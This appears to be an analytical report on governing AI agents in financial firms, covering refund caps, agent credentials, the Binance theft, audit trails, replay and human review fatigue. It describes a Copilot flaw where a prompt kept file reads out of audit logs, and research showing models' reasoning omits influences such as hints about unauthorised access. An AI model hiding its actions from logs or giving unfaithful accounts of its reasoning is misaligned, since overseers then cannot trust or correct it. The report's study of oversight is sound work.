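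SCBX commissioned the paper, and its disclaimer says that the authors prepared it without independent verification and that relying on it for any purpose is "unreasonable". Some of this is boilerplate, as in BNY's notice. Still, although the paper describes its controls in more detail than the BNY accounts do, it offers less evidence that anyone has used them.

### Why a £100 limit can cost £19,000

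Suppose a bank lets an agent issue refunds of up to £100 each without approval, and the payment software enforces the limit. The agent could still make 200 refunds of £95, and the bank would pay out £19,000 without any refund crossing the limit. This could happen by mistake, if the agent misread a notice about delayed bank cards as an offer of compensation and paid everyone who wrote in about it. A fraudster who discovered the limit could cause the same loss on purpose.

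The £100 rule limits the size of each refund but not the number, so the bank can lose up to £100 times the number of refunds the agent makes before anyone stops it. The bank therefore also needs to cap the number of refunds or, more directly, their total value. Tang and colleagues use the term "blast radius" for how far an agent's action spreads before code or a person stops it. They recommend rate limits because knowing an agent's identity doesn't limit what it does.

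The £100 rule alone set no daily maximum. A cumulative cap limits the agent to £2,000 of refunds a day without a person's approval. The agent could make 21 refunds of £95, totalling £1,995, but the software would hold the 22nd for a person to approve because it would bring the total to £2,090.

The bank also has to decide what the cap covers. If it runs 30 copies of the agent and gives each its own cap, the copies could together refund £60,000 a day. A cap per customer would stop one person from claiming repeatedly, but it wouldn't stop 200 people from receiving one refund each. A daily cap also resets every morning, so an agent that wrongly refunds £1,995 on each of 250 working days would cost the bank £498,750. The bank therefore needs a monthly cap as well, or at least someone to investigate an agent that keeps approaching its daily cap.

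A very low cap also causes problems. If ordinary refunds total £600 a day, a £700 cap would send many legitimate refunds to staff on busy days. Customers would wait longer, and staff who see almost only legitimate refunds may stop checking them closely.

Cumulative caps are a particularly clear case for limits enforced by software. An agent may handle each refund in a separate session with no memory of the others, so it can't follow an instruction to stay under £2,000 a day without being given the running total. The payment software has to keep that total and reserve the money for each refund as part of the check. Otherwise, two copies of the agent could each request £95 at the same moment when the total stands at £1,900. If the software checks both requests before recording either, each appears to bring the total to £1,995, so both pass and the real total reaches £2,090.

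Agents also retry tasks automatically. If a refund goes through but the reply gets lost, the agent may send the request again, and the customer is refunded twice, receiving £190 in total. Tang and colleagues' remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label attached to each intended payment. If the payment system receives the same label twice, it pays only once. This is standard practice in payment systems, but it works only if the agent reuses the label when it retries.

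### Whose access does the agent use?

Tiers and caps apply to a login, so their effect depends on whose login the agent uses. If the rent agent used the clerk's login, it would have all of the clerk's access. The same agent could do far more harm when an administrator used it than when a trainee did, so the bank couldn't test it with one set of permissions and assume the results applied to everyone. An attacker who took over an administrator's computer would also gain an agent with the administrator's access.

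Giving an agent its own identity sets what it can access regardless of who is using it, but can let users see records they aren't allowed to open. Suppose the agent may read every customer's account, while a clerk may read only the 5,000 accounts at one branch. If the software checks only the agent's identity, the clerk can get records from other branches by asking the agent.

It is safer to allow an action only if both the agent and the user have permission for it. If the clerk may also change addresses but the agent may not, the agent working for the clerk can read those 5,000 accounts but can't change anything. Tang and colleagues describe an emerging pattern of this sort, in which each credential covers one agent acting for one user, with set permissions, for one session. These credentials are short-lived, so a thief has little time to use a stolen one.

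A valid credential doesn't show that the task is legitimate. 이 points out that attackers can abuse accounts and permissions that a company granted properly, so the company also has to check whether it allows the current action. Tang and colleagues note that withdrawing a credential doesn't stop requests already under way, so withdrawal may come too late.

### Binance and the reach of an internal tool

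The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026 tested how far an internal AI tool could reach. Binance isn't a bank, but like a bank it has to keep most of its employees and software away from customers' money. According to The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026), a Reuters story based on Binance's initial report, the thieves took $6.3 billion. They already controlled one engineer's computer, and on 20 October they used it and an internal AI tool to take over the systems of two developers who worked on the exchange's wallets. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to begin the theft. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea rejected the claim.

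Commentators disagree about how much AI contributed to the Binance hack. Landymore (2026) blamed employees' "vibe coding", which means making software by telling an AI what to write, in the headline of *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, first wrote that the hackers used the AI tool to take control of the wallets, but later wrote that they used it to reach the two developers' systems and started the theft itself with stolen credentials.

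Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, gives the tool a smaller role. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he calls its use the only new element of the attack: "not that the attacker had AI. It is that the victim did." He says the other steps were familiar and needed no AI, and that the weaknesses included an overly broad permission to deploy software. Segal's company sells a system for detecting suspicious activity on video calls, but this argument does little to promote it. 이, writing the day before Binance published its report, thought the attackers had probably used AI hacking tools because the exchange's defences were supposed to be so strong. They may have, but Segal's list shows that they could have managed without such tools.

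Segal's reading fits the published facts best, but they leave out most of the important details about the tool, including whether it was an agent, whose access it used and what it was supposed to do. It may have inherited the engineer's access or had wider access of its own. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls. This suggests that the old controls were too loose, though a company might rebuild anything that intruders had touched.

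No published account describes the tool itself moving money. A firm that ranked the tool by its direct actions could easily have put it on a low tier, yet the tool helped the attackers reach people whose access led to the wallets. Firms should therefore rank an internal tool both by what it does directly and by what someone could reach through it.

The theft also shows why firms need to practise revoking permissions. The Korea Times reports that Binance responded more slowly because, during the attack, it had to build new procedures for revoking them. The last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first.

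### Agents that customers bring

Banks also face the problem of inherited access when customers use outside agents to manage their money. If a customer gives an agent their password, the bank sees a valid login and may not be able to tell who is using it or what the customer agreed to. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* reported in a headline that banks had detected agents accessing customer accounts and even attempting transactions in breach of policy. Daly reports that JPMorgan, Bank of America, Citigroup, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley had restricted or blocked outside agents because they struggled to tell authorised activity from a rogue agent's.

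Citi's policy separates reading data from acting on accounts. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that outside agents may not log in to customers' accounts or make transactions on Citi's platforms, but customers can still give certain data-sharing providers limited, read-only access. Bank of America is keeping its restrictions while it works out who is liable for payments that an AI authorises, and it wants a person to approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan will not let outside agents operate in its systems until it has finished building its own protective tools.

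The banks lack a reliable way to check what a customer has authorised an agent to do. The FIDO Alliance, which sets authentication standards, is working on digital credentials that would let an agent identify a verified person who had authorised it to do particular things within set limits. A bank could then enforce those limits in its own software, much as it would for its own agent. Andrew Shikiar, who heads the alliance, told Daly that blocking or limiting agents is right until such credentials exist.

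Banks also have a commercial reason to keep these agents out, because an agent could move a customer's idle cash to an account that pays more interest. Albu cites an estimate by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings. The security concern is also real, and regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions. The banks' motives will be easier to judge once customers can prove what they have authorised an agent to do, because a bank that still refuses to let the agent move money will need another explanation.

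## What do firms record about an agent's actions, and what can an auditor rebuild from it?

An auditor often arrives months after an agent has acted. By then the customer's record may have changed, the clerk may have left and the supplier may have replaced the model. The auditor therefore has to rely mostly on the audit trail, the stored record of what happened. It needs to show who authorised the action, which version of the model ran and with which instructions. It also needs to show what the agent read, which tools it called and what they returned, as well as who approved the result and what that person had seen. Firms tend to describe their logs as "auditable" or "traceable", which could mean that the logs contain all of these details or only a couple.

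### One payment correction

Suppose an agent fills in missing country codes on cross-border payments, as BNY's does. A payment to a joinery firm at 12 Station Road, York, arrives with no country. The agent looks up the address and proposes the code for the United Kingdom, and a reviewer approves it. Three weeks later the payment comes back, because the joinery firm is in York, Western Australia. A complete record of the correction might look like this:

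| Field | Entry | What an auditor couldn't establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Case and time | Payment 88213, 3 March, 10:14:07 | Which payment this was, and the order of events |
| Agent identity | Payments agent, copy 7 | Whether an agent or a clerk acted |
| Authority | Standing task from the payments manager, permission set 12 | Who authorised the action, and within what limits |
| Model | The supplier's exact version name, with settings | Which model ran |
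| Instructions | Version 31 | What the bank had told the agent to do |
| Input | The payment as it arrived, country field blank | What the agent read |
| Tool call | Address lookup for "12 Station Road, York" | Which tools the agent called, and with what request |
| Tool reply | Two matches: United Kingdom and Western Australia | Whether the tool or the agent made the mistake |
| Proposal | Country code GB | What the agent wanted to change |
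| Approval | D. Shah, opened 10:14:56, approved 10:15:02; the screen showed the address and "GB" | Who approved, when, and on what information |
| Result | The payment system's receipt, 10:15:03 | Whether the approved change took effect |
| Fingerprints | Codes calculated from this record and the one before it | Whether anyone has altered the log since |

With this record, an auditor can find the fault in a few minutes. The mapping service worked properly, because it returned both towns. The agent chose one and didn't tell the reviewer about the other. The reviewer spent only six seconds on the payment, but a full minute might not have helped, since the screen didn't show that there was a second match. The bank should change what the agent shows to reviewers.

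Without the tool's reply, the auditor couldn't rule out that the mapping service had returned only the British town, in which case the agent did nothing wrong. Without a record of what was on the reviewer's screen, the auditor would probably blame the reviewer. If the log contained only "approved: yes", with no name or time, the auditor couldn't tell whether someone approved the change before it was made or filled in the entry afterwards.

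Some log fields are easy to fill in too vaguely. Suppliers often let customers request a model by a general name that points to whichever version is current, so a log that stores only that name could refer to three different models in a year. An entry such as "standard payment instructions" has the same problem if staff have edited the instructions since.

Storage cost is a poor reason to leave fields out of a record. If each record takes 50 kilobytes and the bank makes 5,000 corrections a day, seven years of records come to about 640 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. Privacy is a better reason to record less, because a log of everything an agent reads is a second copy of customers' data. The bank has to restrict who can open the log and keep passwords out of it.

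### How a hash chain exposes changes

A detailed record is much less useful if someone could have edited it. A common protection is a hash function, which turns any amount of text into a short code, or fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same fingerprint.

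In a hash chain, each record contains the fingerprint of the one before. If R₅₀₂ is the content of record 502 and F is the hash function, the record's fingerprint is H₅₀₂ = F(R₅₀₂, H₅₀₁). Suppose the York correction is record 502, and someone edits it to suggest that the reviewer saw both towns. The content no longer matches H₅₀₂. That person can calculate a new H₅₀₂, but record 503 still contains the old one. Correcting record 503 changes its fingerprint, which then doesn't match the copy in record 504, and so on to the end of the log.

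If the log has reached record 9,000, the culprit has to rewrite 8,499 records. A computer can do that in well under a second, so the chain alone gives little protection against someone who controls the whole log. The bank also needs to send the latest fingerprint, perhaps every hour, to somebody the culprit can't reach, such as internal audit or an outside company. If anyone then changes a record from before the last copy was sent, the fingerprints won't match. A hash chain therefore makes a log tamper-evident, meaning that the bank can detect a change but can't prevent it.

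A hash chain also can't show that a record was true or complete when the software wrote it. A false entry gets a valid fingerprint, and an action that never reached the log leaves no break in the chain. To find missing entries, the auditor needs a second record from a different program. If the payment system lists 40 changes under the agent's login and the agent's log contains 38, the log is missing two.

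### The Copilot logging gap

Customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot had missing entries of this kind in 2025. When an employee asks Copilot to summarise a file, the audit log normally records that Copilot opened it on the employee's behalf. In July 2025 a researcher at Pistachio, which sells security training and monitoring, noticed that this entry was sometimes missing. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes how a user could cause this deliberately by asking Copilot not to include a link to the file. Copilot still produced the summary, but the log didn't record that it had opened the file. An employee about to join a competitor could have used this to read files unnoticed. The researcher first found the problem by accident, so ordinary users had probably left gaps in their employers' logs too.

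Pistachio doesn't explain the cause. The connection with the link suggests that Microsoft's software logged only the files that Copilot cited in its answer, not every file it opened. If so, a user could change what was logged by asking, which is the same weakness as a refund limit that exists only in an agent's instructions. Pistachio also notes that when Copilot reads a file, the log records a Copilot event instead of an ordinary file access. When the Copilot event was missing, a company may have had no other entry showing that the file was read.

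Pistachio says that Copilot's behaviour had already changed six days after the report, and that Microsoft promised a full fix for 17 August. Microsoft rated the flaw "important", the level below "critical". It declined to issue a CVE, the public identifier that security teams use to track known flaws, and told the researcher on 14 August that it had no plans to disclose the problem, because customers would receive the fix automatically. But the fix can't restore the missing log entries, and a company that never heard of the flaw would have no reason to distrust its earlier logs.

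This is only Pistachio's account, and the company has a commercial interest in security problems. It is still fairly convincing because it gives dates, quotes Microsoft's messages and describes a test that any customer could have repeated before the fix. Pistachio also says that Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had disclosed the same problem a year earlier. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, gives a similar account, but its summary is AI-generated and adds little confirmation.

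Microsoft had another logging gap soon afterwards in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents. Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, reports that from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, the tool failed to log certain administrative actions for sharing and publishing agents and for changing their authentication and logging settings. An auditor would need those entries to establish who published a particular version of an agent during that period and whether anyone switched off its logging.

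Nobody had tampered with either log, so a hash chain would have shown nothing wrong. A customer could have found the Copilot gap by asking the assistant to summarise 50 known files, wording the request differently each time, and counting the log entries. Perhaps few banks run such tests, since most firms in the UK survey rely mainly on their suppliers' assurances.

### Why running it again may give another answer

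An auditor with a complete log can reconstruct the York correction by reading what the agent received, did and returned. Replaying the correction means giving the agent the same input again. A replay can't establish what happened the first time, because the same input can produce a different output.

One cause is that the software is usually designed to pick each piece of text at random. The language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece, and the software picks the more likely ones more often. If the model gives "GB" a probability of 80% and "refer to a person" 20%, about one run in five will end with a referral. The bank could replay the York payment, see the agent refer it to a person, and wrongly conclude that the original record was false.

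Customers can often turn the random choice off, so that the software always picks the most likely text, but the output may still vary because of rounding. For example, a computer that keeps only three digits can get two different answers when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it gets 100.4 and rounds to 100, then does the same with the second 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. Real computers keep more digits, but a model does billions of such sums, and their order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and that word affects the rest of the text.

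In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times with random sampling turned off and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote parts of the software so that the server's load no longer affected the order in which numbers were added, all 1,000 answers were identical. A bank that runs a model on its own servers could make the same change, though the model would run more slowly. If the bank rents the model, it depends on the supplier to make the change.

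Perfectly repeatable software wouldn't be enough to reproduce an agent's run if the supplier had withdrawn the model or the mapping service had updated its data. For a fair replay, the bank has to give the agent the stored tool replies instead of making new calls. This also prevents the replay from sending a second payment.

Replay is more useful as an experiment than as proof of what happened. The auditor could replay the York payment 200 times with the British town first in the mapping service's reply, and 200 times with the Australian one first. If the agent nearly always chooses whichever town comes first, the bank has found a likely cause and can test a fix the same way.

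### What the agent wrote about its reasons

Reading the agent's explanation would be much quicker, but it may not give the real reason for an action. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and firms can store it, as BNY says it does. In the York case, the agent might have written that the address followed the British format. That could be why it chose "GB", or the explanation could be plausible but unrelated to the choice, because the model would have picked the first match anyway.

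*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested how often a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor thought the answer was C. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the change, so they checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 39%. An auditor would particularly want to know about the hints that presented the answer as the result of unauthorised access to a system. Claude mentioned those 41% of the time and R1 19%.

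Both models are now well out of date, and bank payment records differ from exam questions, so the percentages may not carry over. But Anthropic sells models to banks and had little commercial reason to publish this result. The experiment also shows why reading the reasoning isn't a sufficient check. The researchers could tell what was missing only because they had planted the hint.

Stored reasoning can still help an auditor. If the agent wrote that it had found two towns and would ignore one, the auditor would know where to look. A sensible explanation is weaker evidence than such an admission, because the model could have produced it whatever the real cause was. It can't replace the tool's reply, which in the York case shows the second match whether or not the agent mentioned it.

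### The FIS and Anthropic agent

The anti-money-laundering agent from FIS, which provides software and data systems to thousands of financial institutions, and Anthropic is an example of how much suppliers promise about logs. When a bank's software flags an unusual pattern, an investigator gathers evidence and decides whether to file a suspicious activity report with the government. FIS (2026) announced on 4 May that the agent would assemble the evidence, compare the activity with known laundering patterns and bring the highest-risk cases to investigators. FIS also promised that every conclusion would be traceable and that its platform would record every decision.

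The agent wasn't live at that point. FIS listed two banks, BMO and Amalgamated Bank, as "in development" with it and planned general availability for the second half of 2026. Three days later, Amalgamated Bank (2026) called the project a pilot and itself a design partner. It said its investigators would keep full authority over decisions and filings, and it gave auditability as a design goal, with outputs "designed to be transparent, traceable, and auditable". Anthropic's *Claude for financial services*, an undated product page, also quotes FIS as saying "we're building" the agent.

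FIS put its AML Investigations Agent on sale in October, according to a release that Targeted News Service carried on 16 October. Any US bank can buy it, including those that aren't FIS clients, according to FinTech Global's *FIS opens AML agent to non-clients as alert volumes soar* (2026). Its availability doesn't show whether BMO or Amalgamated has moved from the pilot to production. The two October accounts differ on who built the agent. FinTech Global calls it "Anthropic-built", while FIS says it built the agent with support from Anthropic. A bank's auditor would need to know who built it before deciding whom to ask about a change in its behaviour.

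Jonathan Pelosi of Anthropic says in the May release that every conclusion the agent reaches "links back to its source data." Such links would let an investigator check what the agent included, but not what it left out. Suppose a customer makes 60 cash deposits at two branches, each just below the amount that triggers a report, and the agent retrieves only one branch's records. Every sentence in its summary could link to a genuine deposit, and the case could still look much less suspicious than it is. To catch this, an auditor needs to compare the records that existed with a log of every search the agent made, including those that failed or returned nothing.

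The same is true of cases that the agent ranks as low-risk. An investigator who decides every case still relies on the agent's ranking to choose where to spend time. An auditor would want the full ranked list from that day and a sample of low-ranked cases that people had investigated from scratch.

FIS also says that it keeps the audit layer on infrastructure it controls, even when a bank's data comes from another company's systems. A shared log may be better than one a small bank could build. But FIS would then hold the main evidence about its own product, and the Copilot case shows that a customer can be unaware of a gap in a supplier's log. A bank that runs its core systems elsewhere could compare FIS's log with its own record of what the agent requested. If FIS runs the core systems too, both records may come from FIS.

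The May release lists three measures for evaluating the agent: cost per case, low-value manual work and review time. None of them would show whether the agent misses evidence or whether its log is complete. The speedup FIS promises also varies within the release, from "hours to minutes" to "days to minutes". FNBO, a bank in Omaha, makes the more modest claim that its own agents halve the time it takes to research fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*).

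### Legal duties to keep logs

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, in enough detail to help identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Articles 19 and 26 require providers, which supply these systems, and deployers, which use them, to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Banks must keep these logs as part of the records they already hold under financial services law.

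These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU delayed them. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a law firm's summary. The rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Shumaker's *EU AI Act*, another law firm's summary, includes credit scoring among those uses.

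Most of the agents banks have described so far probably fall outside these rules. Annex III covers systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals but exempts those that detect financial fraud, and it doesn't list the correction of payment details. FIS plans an agent for credit decisions, which would probably be covered if a bank used it to assess individuals in the EU.

Even for high-risk systems, the Act leaves much of the detail to firms. Article 12 sets out a minimum list of fields only for certain biometric systems, so a bank must decide whether to store tool replies or what a reviewer saw. Six months of logs is also too little for an auditor to test a control over a full year. Other laws can require more. US banks, for example, must keep a suspicious activity report and its supporting documents for five years after filing. But if an agent's poor summary leads an investigator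 not to file, that rule doesn't apply, and the bank needs its own policy for keeping the agent's log.

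## Where do people check an agent's work, and how many errors do they catch?

Banks rely heavily on human checkpoints, where a person must review or approve an agent's work before it takes effect. Firms have described in some detail where they put these checkpoints, but there is less evidence on how many errors people catch there. A log can show that a reviewer approved a payment correction after six seconds, but not whether the reviewer would have stopped a wrong one. The best evidence comes from computer programmers rather than bank staff.

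### Where firms put the person

The strictest check is to have a person approve every action. *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026) reports that agents at UBS can execute trades and money transfers after a financial adviser approves them. Morgan Stanley says its agents will have no autonomy over portfolio decisions. An adviser who knows the client has a good chance of noticing a strange trade, at least while there are few trades to approve.

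The insurer Allianz has described a similar check on much smaller sums. Its Project Nemo, launched in Australia in July 2025, handles claims of up to AUD 500 for food that spoiled during a power cut. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* gives the example of a customer in Adelaide who claims AUD 250 after a 20-hour outage. A planner agent starts the work and a cyber agent monitors data security. Other agents check the policy, look for a matching storm, screen for fraud and calculate the payout. The seventh, an audit agent, summarises their work for a claims professional, who decides whether to pay. The case reaches that person in under five minutes.

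The reviewer therefore starts from a summary that an agent wrote. If the weather agent matched a storm on the wrong side of the city, the reviewer might read only that there was a storm. The check is much stronger if the reviewer also sees the weather record and the policy, but Allianz doesn't describe the rest of the screen.

Allianz has also changed its description of the check. In the first account, an executive says that payout decisions are "never automated." Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, from March 2026, says that "potential rejections are escalated to experienced claims handlers." On that wording, the software could pay an ordinary claim without anyone looking at it. The difference may just be loose writing. If Allianz did change the process, that could be sensible, because wrongly paying AUD 250 costs an insurer little, while a wrongful rejection hurts a customer who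 has just been through a storm. But then nobody would check the payments for fraud that the fraud agent had missed. Accounts of the project's status also differ, and Insurance News, a trade publication, called it a pilot.

Many firms want a person to approve only the items above some threshold, which can be an amount of money or a degree of doubt. At Allianz's pet insurance business in Germany, software reads the vet's invoice, compares it with the policy and sends uncertain cases to staff. In 2025 it processed 49.7% of claims with no human involvement. The software may not strictly be an agent, but the checkpoint would work the same way for one. It catches errors only if the software flags the cases it gets wrong. It would have missed the error of the agent that put the joinery firm in the wrong York, because that agent ignored the second match.

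Goldman Sachs plans to use agents based on Anthropic's Claude for the exceptions that rule-based software can't handle in trade accounting and in vetting new clients, according to American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding*. Marco Argenti, Goldman's chief information officer, describes "micro decisions within boundaries," such as whether to ask a client for another document, and Goldman keeps a human in the loop. In February 2026, Argenti called the work early-stage and gave no launch date, according to OODA Loop's *Goldman Sachs is tapping Anthropic's AI model to automate accounting, compliance roles*, so the plans don't show how well these checkpoints work.

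In sample review, people check a portion of the agent's work after it has taken effect. Named firms say little about how they choose their samples. The nearest example is again Allianz, where managers of the food-spoilage agents have dashboards that compare the AI's outputs with the actual outcomes of claims. This comparison could show that the agents are getting worse, but not if staff nearly always accept the agents' recommendations, because the recommendations would then become the outcomes.

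In the loosest arrangement, people monitor the agents and can stop them. Otera's *Allianz Partners transforms claims, targeting €300M in profit uplift*, a supplier's case study about Allianz's assistance and travel insurance arm, says that agents run entire business processes "without human intervention" while operators can trace and override any action. An override is useful while a claim is still in the queue, but much less so after the firm has paid it.

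Firms don't use the names of these arrangements consistently. Allianz defines "human-in-the-loop" oversight as having designated people who monitor the AI and can intervene. Supervisors would call that a human on the loop, so readers can't assume that "human-in-the-loop" in a case study means someone approves the agent's work in advance.

### Ten hours of checking

Suppose a bank's agent proposes 1,200 payment corrections a day and people check each one for 30 seconds, which takes ten hours in total. If 2% of the proposals are wrong, there are 24 errors a day. Reviewers who catch 70% of them miss about seven. Over 250 working days, roughly 1,800 wrong corrections would reach the payment system with a reviewer's approval.

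The general formula is:

errors that pass = N × e × (1 − c)

Here N is the number of items, e is the share that are wrong, and c is the share of errors that reviewers catch. If people review only some items, c is still a share of all errors, including those in items nobody reviews. The table applies the formula to other arrangements. It assumes that software can pick out a risky tenth of the items, which contains half the errors, and that reviewers catch 90% of errors when they have two minutes per item and 30% when they have six seconds.

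| Arrangement | Review time a day | Errors caught | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check all 1,200 items for 30 seconds each | 10 hours | 17 | 7 |
| Check a random tenth for 30 seconds each | 1 hour | 2 | 22 |
| Check the riskiest tenth for 2 minutes each | 4 hours | 11 | 13 |
| Check five times as many items with the same staff, 6 seconds each | 10 hours | 36 | 84 |

Random sampling stops few errors, but it can reveal a change in the agent's error rate with little work. On a normal day, the reviewer of the random tenth finds one or two errors. If the agent's error rate tripled to 6%, the reviewer would find about five. That many or more would turn up on only about one normal day in 35, so a manager would have good reason to investigate. By then, 67 of that day's 72 errors would have gone through.

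Checking the riskiest tenth of items catches more errors per hour than checking everything, provided the software can identify which items are risky. Some checks don't need a language model. Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at Forrester, told American Banker that a bank can use ordinary software to compare a settlement amount extracted by Claude with the ledger. People can then focus on questions that software can't resolve.

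Argenti expects the same group of people at Goldman to handle five to ten times as many cases. This needn't mean rushed decisions. If a case used to take an hour, with 50 minutes spent gathering documents and ten spent deciding, an agent that did all the gathering would let staff handle six times as many cases and still spend ten minutes deciding each one. The danger comes if the extra volume leaves them less time than that.

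Checking also has to take less work than doing the task. Chris Churchman, who runs Goldman's Marquee platform, makes this point in 华尔街见闻's *高盛的“AI实战”*, a Chinese article based on a podcast interview. If 90% of the facts in an answer are right but the user can't tell which 10% are wrong, the user has to check them all, and the work moves from writing to verification. Checking a country code takes seconds, whereas repairing a payment by hand takes minutes, so the agent still saves time. A long credit memo may take as much work to check as to write.

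A checkpoint also becomes less useful as the agent improves. At an error rate of 0.2%, the bank would have two to three errors a day, and a reviewer would see one about every four hours. If boredom cut the catch rate to 30%, fewer than two errors a day would get through, which is still much better than seven. But ten hours of review would then stop less than one error a day, and the bank might gain more by moving the reviewers to riskier work.

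### Approval fatigue

The 70% in this example is an assumption, and the published experiments give reason to doubt it. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, has a manual setting in which it asks the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue," in which people who approve many requests stop paying close attention to them.

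Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are safe, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a piece of work. They seem to check plans more closely than commands, although they may also reject a safe plan because they want something else.

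Anthropic also tested whether people notice dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other requests.

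Fatigue can explain the drop from 17% to 5%, but it can't explain why five out of six testers approved a dangerous command near the start. Some may not have recognised the danger, and others may not have cared because the project wasn't theirs and nothing bad could happen to them. The drop could also have another explanation, since Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when the dangerous request appeared, and people who click quickly may reach their fiftieth request sooner.

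An automated check that uses a model to review each command blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it allowed, so adding their reviews to the automated check would have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point. Anthropic published these results to justify making its automated check the default, so it had a reason to welcome evidence that people performed poorly. It still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

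Outside the experiment, many users let the agent take at least some actions without approval. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and by June 2026 almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an earlier Anthropic study, found that use of automatic approval rose from about 20% among new users to more than 40% among the most experienced. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, about 9% of the time compared with 5% for new users. They seem to monitor the agent as it works instead of approving each action. Some may also have found the default setting too cautious from the start and taken a while to change it.

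Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The agent may have needed less help, or people may have stopped checking its work, and the count alone doesn't show which.

### Do reviewers get careless, or does the agent get better?

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used public records from GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, to follow 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes written by AI agents. The data covered 11,429 reviews over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the early half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the late half. Most of the remaining reviews were comments rather than rejections.

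Reviewers also left fewer comments on specific lines of code, down from 1.01 per review in their earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest. The typical wait before a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which Yu and colleagues attribute to a longer queue rather than closer reading. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

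The researchers think habituation fits this pattern better than a reasonable growth in trust, mainly because the reviewers who became more approving also cut back most on comments. But reviewers mostly comment when they see a problem, so if the agents' code improved, careful reviewers would also approve more and comment less. All four agents with enough reviews to compare received updates in 2025, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no direct measure of code quality. Scrutiny may have declined, but the data can't show that more errors got through.

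Interviews give a better idea of what reviewers actually do. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, spoke to 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers put a lot of effort into instructing agents and planning with them, but rarely watched them work. When they reviewed the results, they often relied on shortcuts:

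- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They treated code that passed its tests as correct, even when the agent had written the tests.
- They skimmed the output and the agent's explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject well enough to judge.

One developer had shipped a feature in a programming language that was new to him a month earlier. He said he had reviewed every line and "they looked legit." He probably had, but he had little basis for spotting a bad one. Another developer also read every line, because colleagues would expect him to know exactly how the code worked. So not everyone takes shortcuts, and we can't tell from 17 interviews how common they are. Dhanorkar and colleagues also note that these developers gave agents fairly small tasks, which made it easier to skip live monitoring.

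*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper, makes the broadest case against relying on reviewers. It argues that overseeing agents wears away the abilities that oversight requires, because reviewers get tired, tend to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong (automation bias), and over time lose the skill of doing the work themselves. The paper has no new data, and it shares an author with the interview study, so the two aren't independent.

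Losing this skill could matter a great deal in banks. The BNY reviewers who sent back some of the payment agent's responses had learned the job under the old process. Someone hired next year may never repair a payment by hand and may not recognize a suspicious one. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that staff regularly do the task without AI, which would preserve the skill but give up some of the saving.

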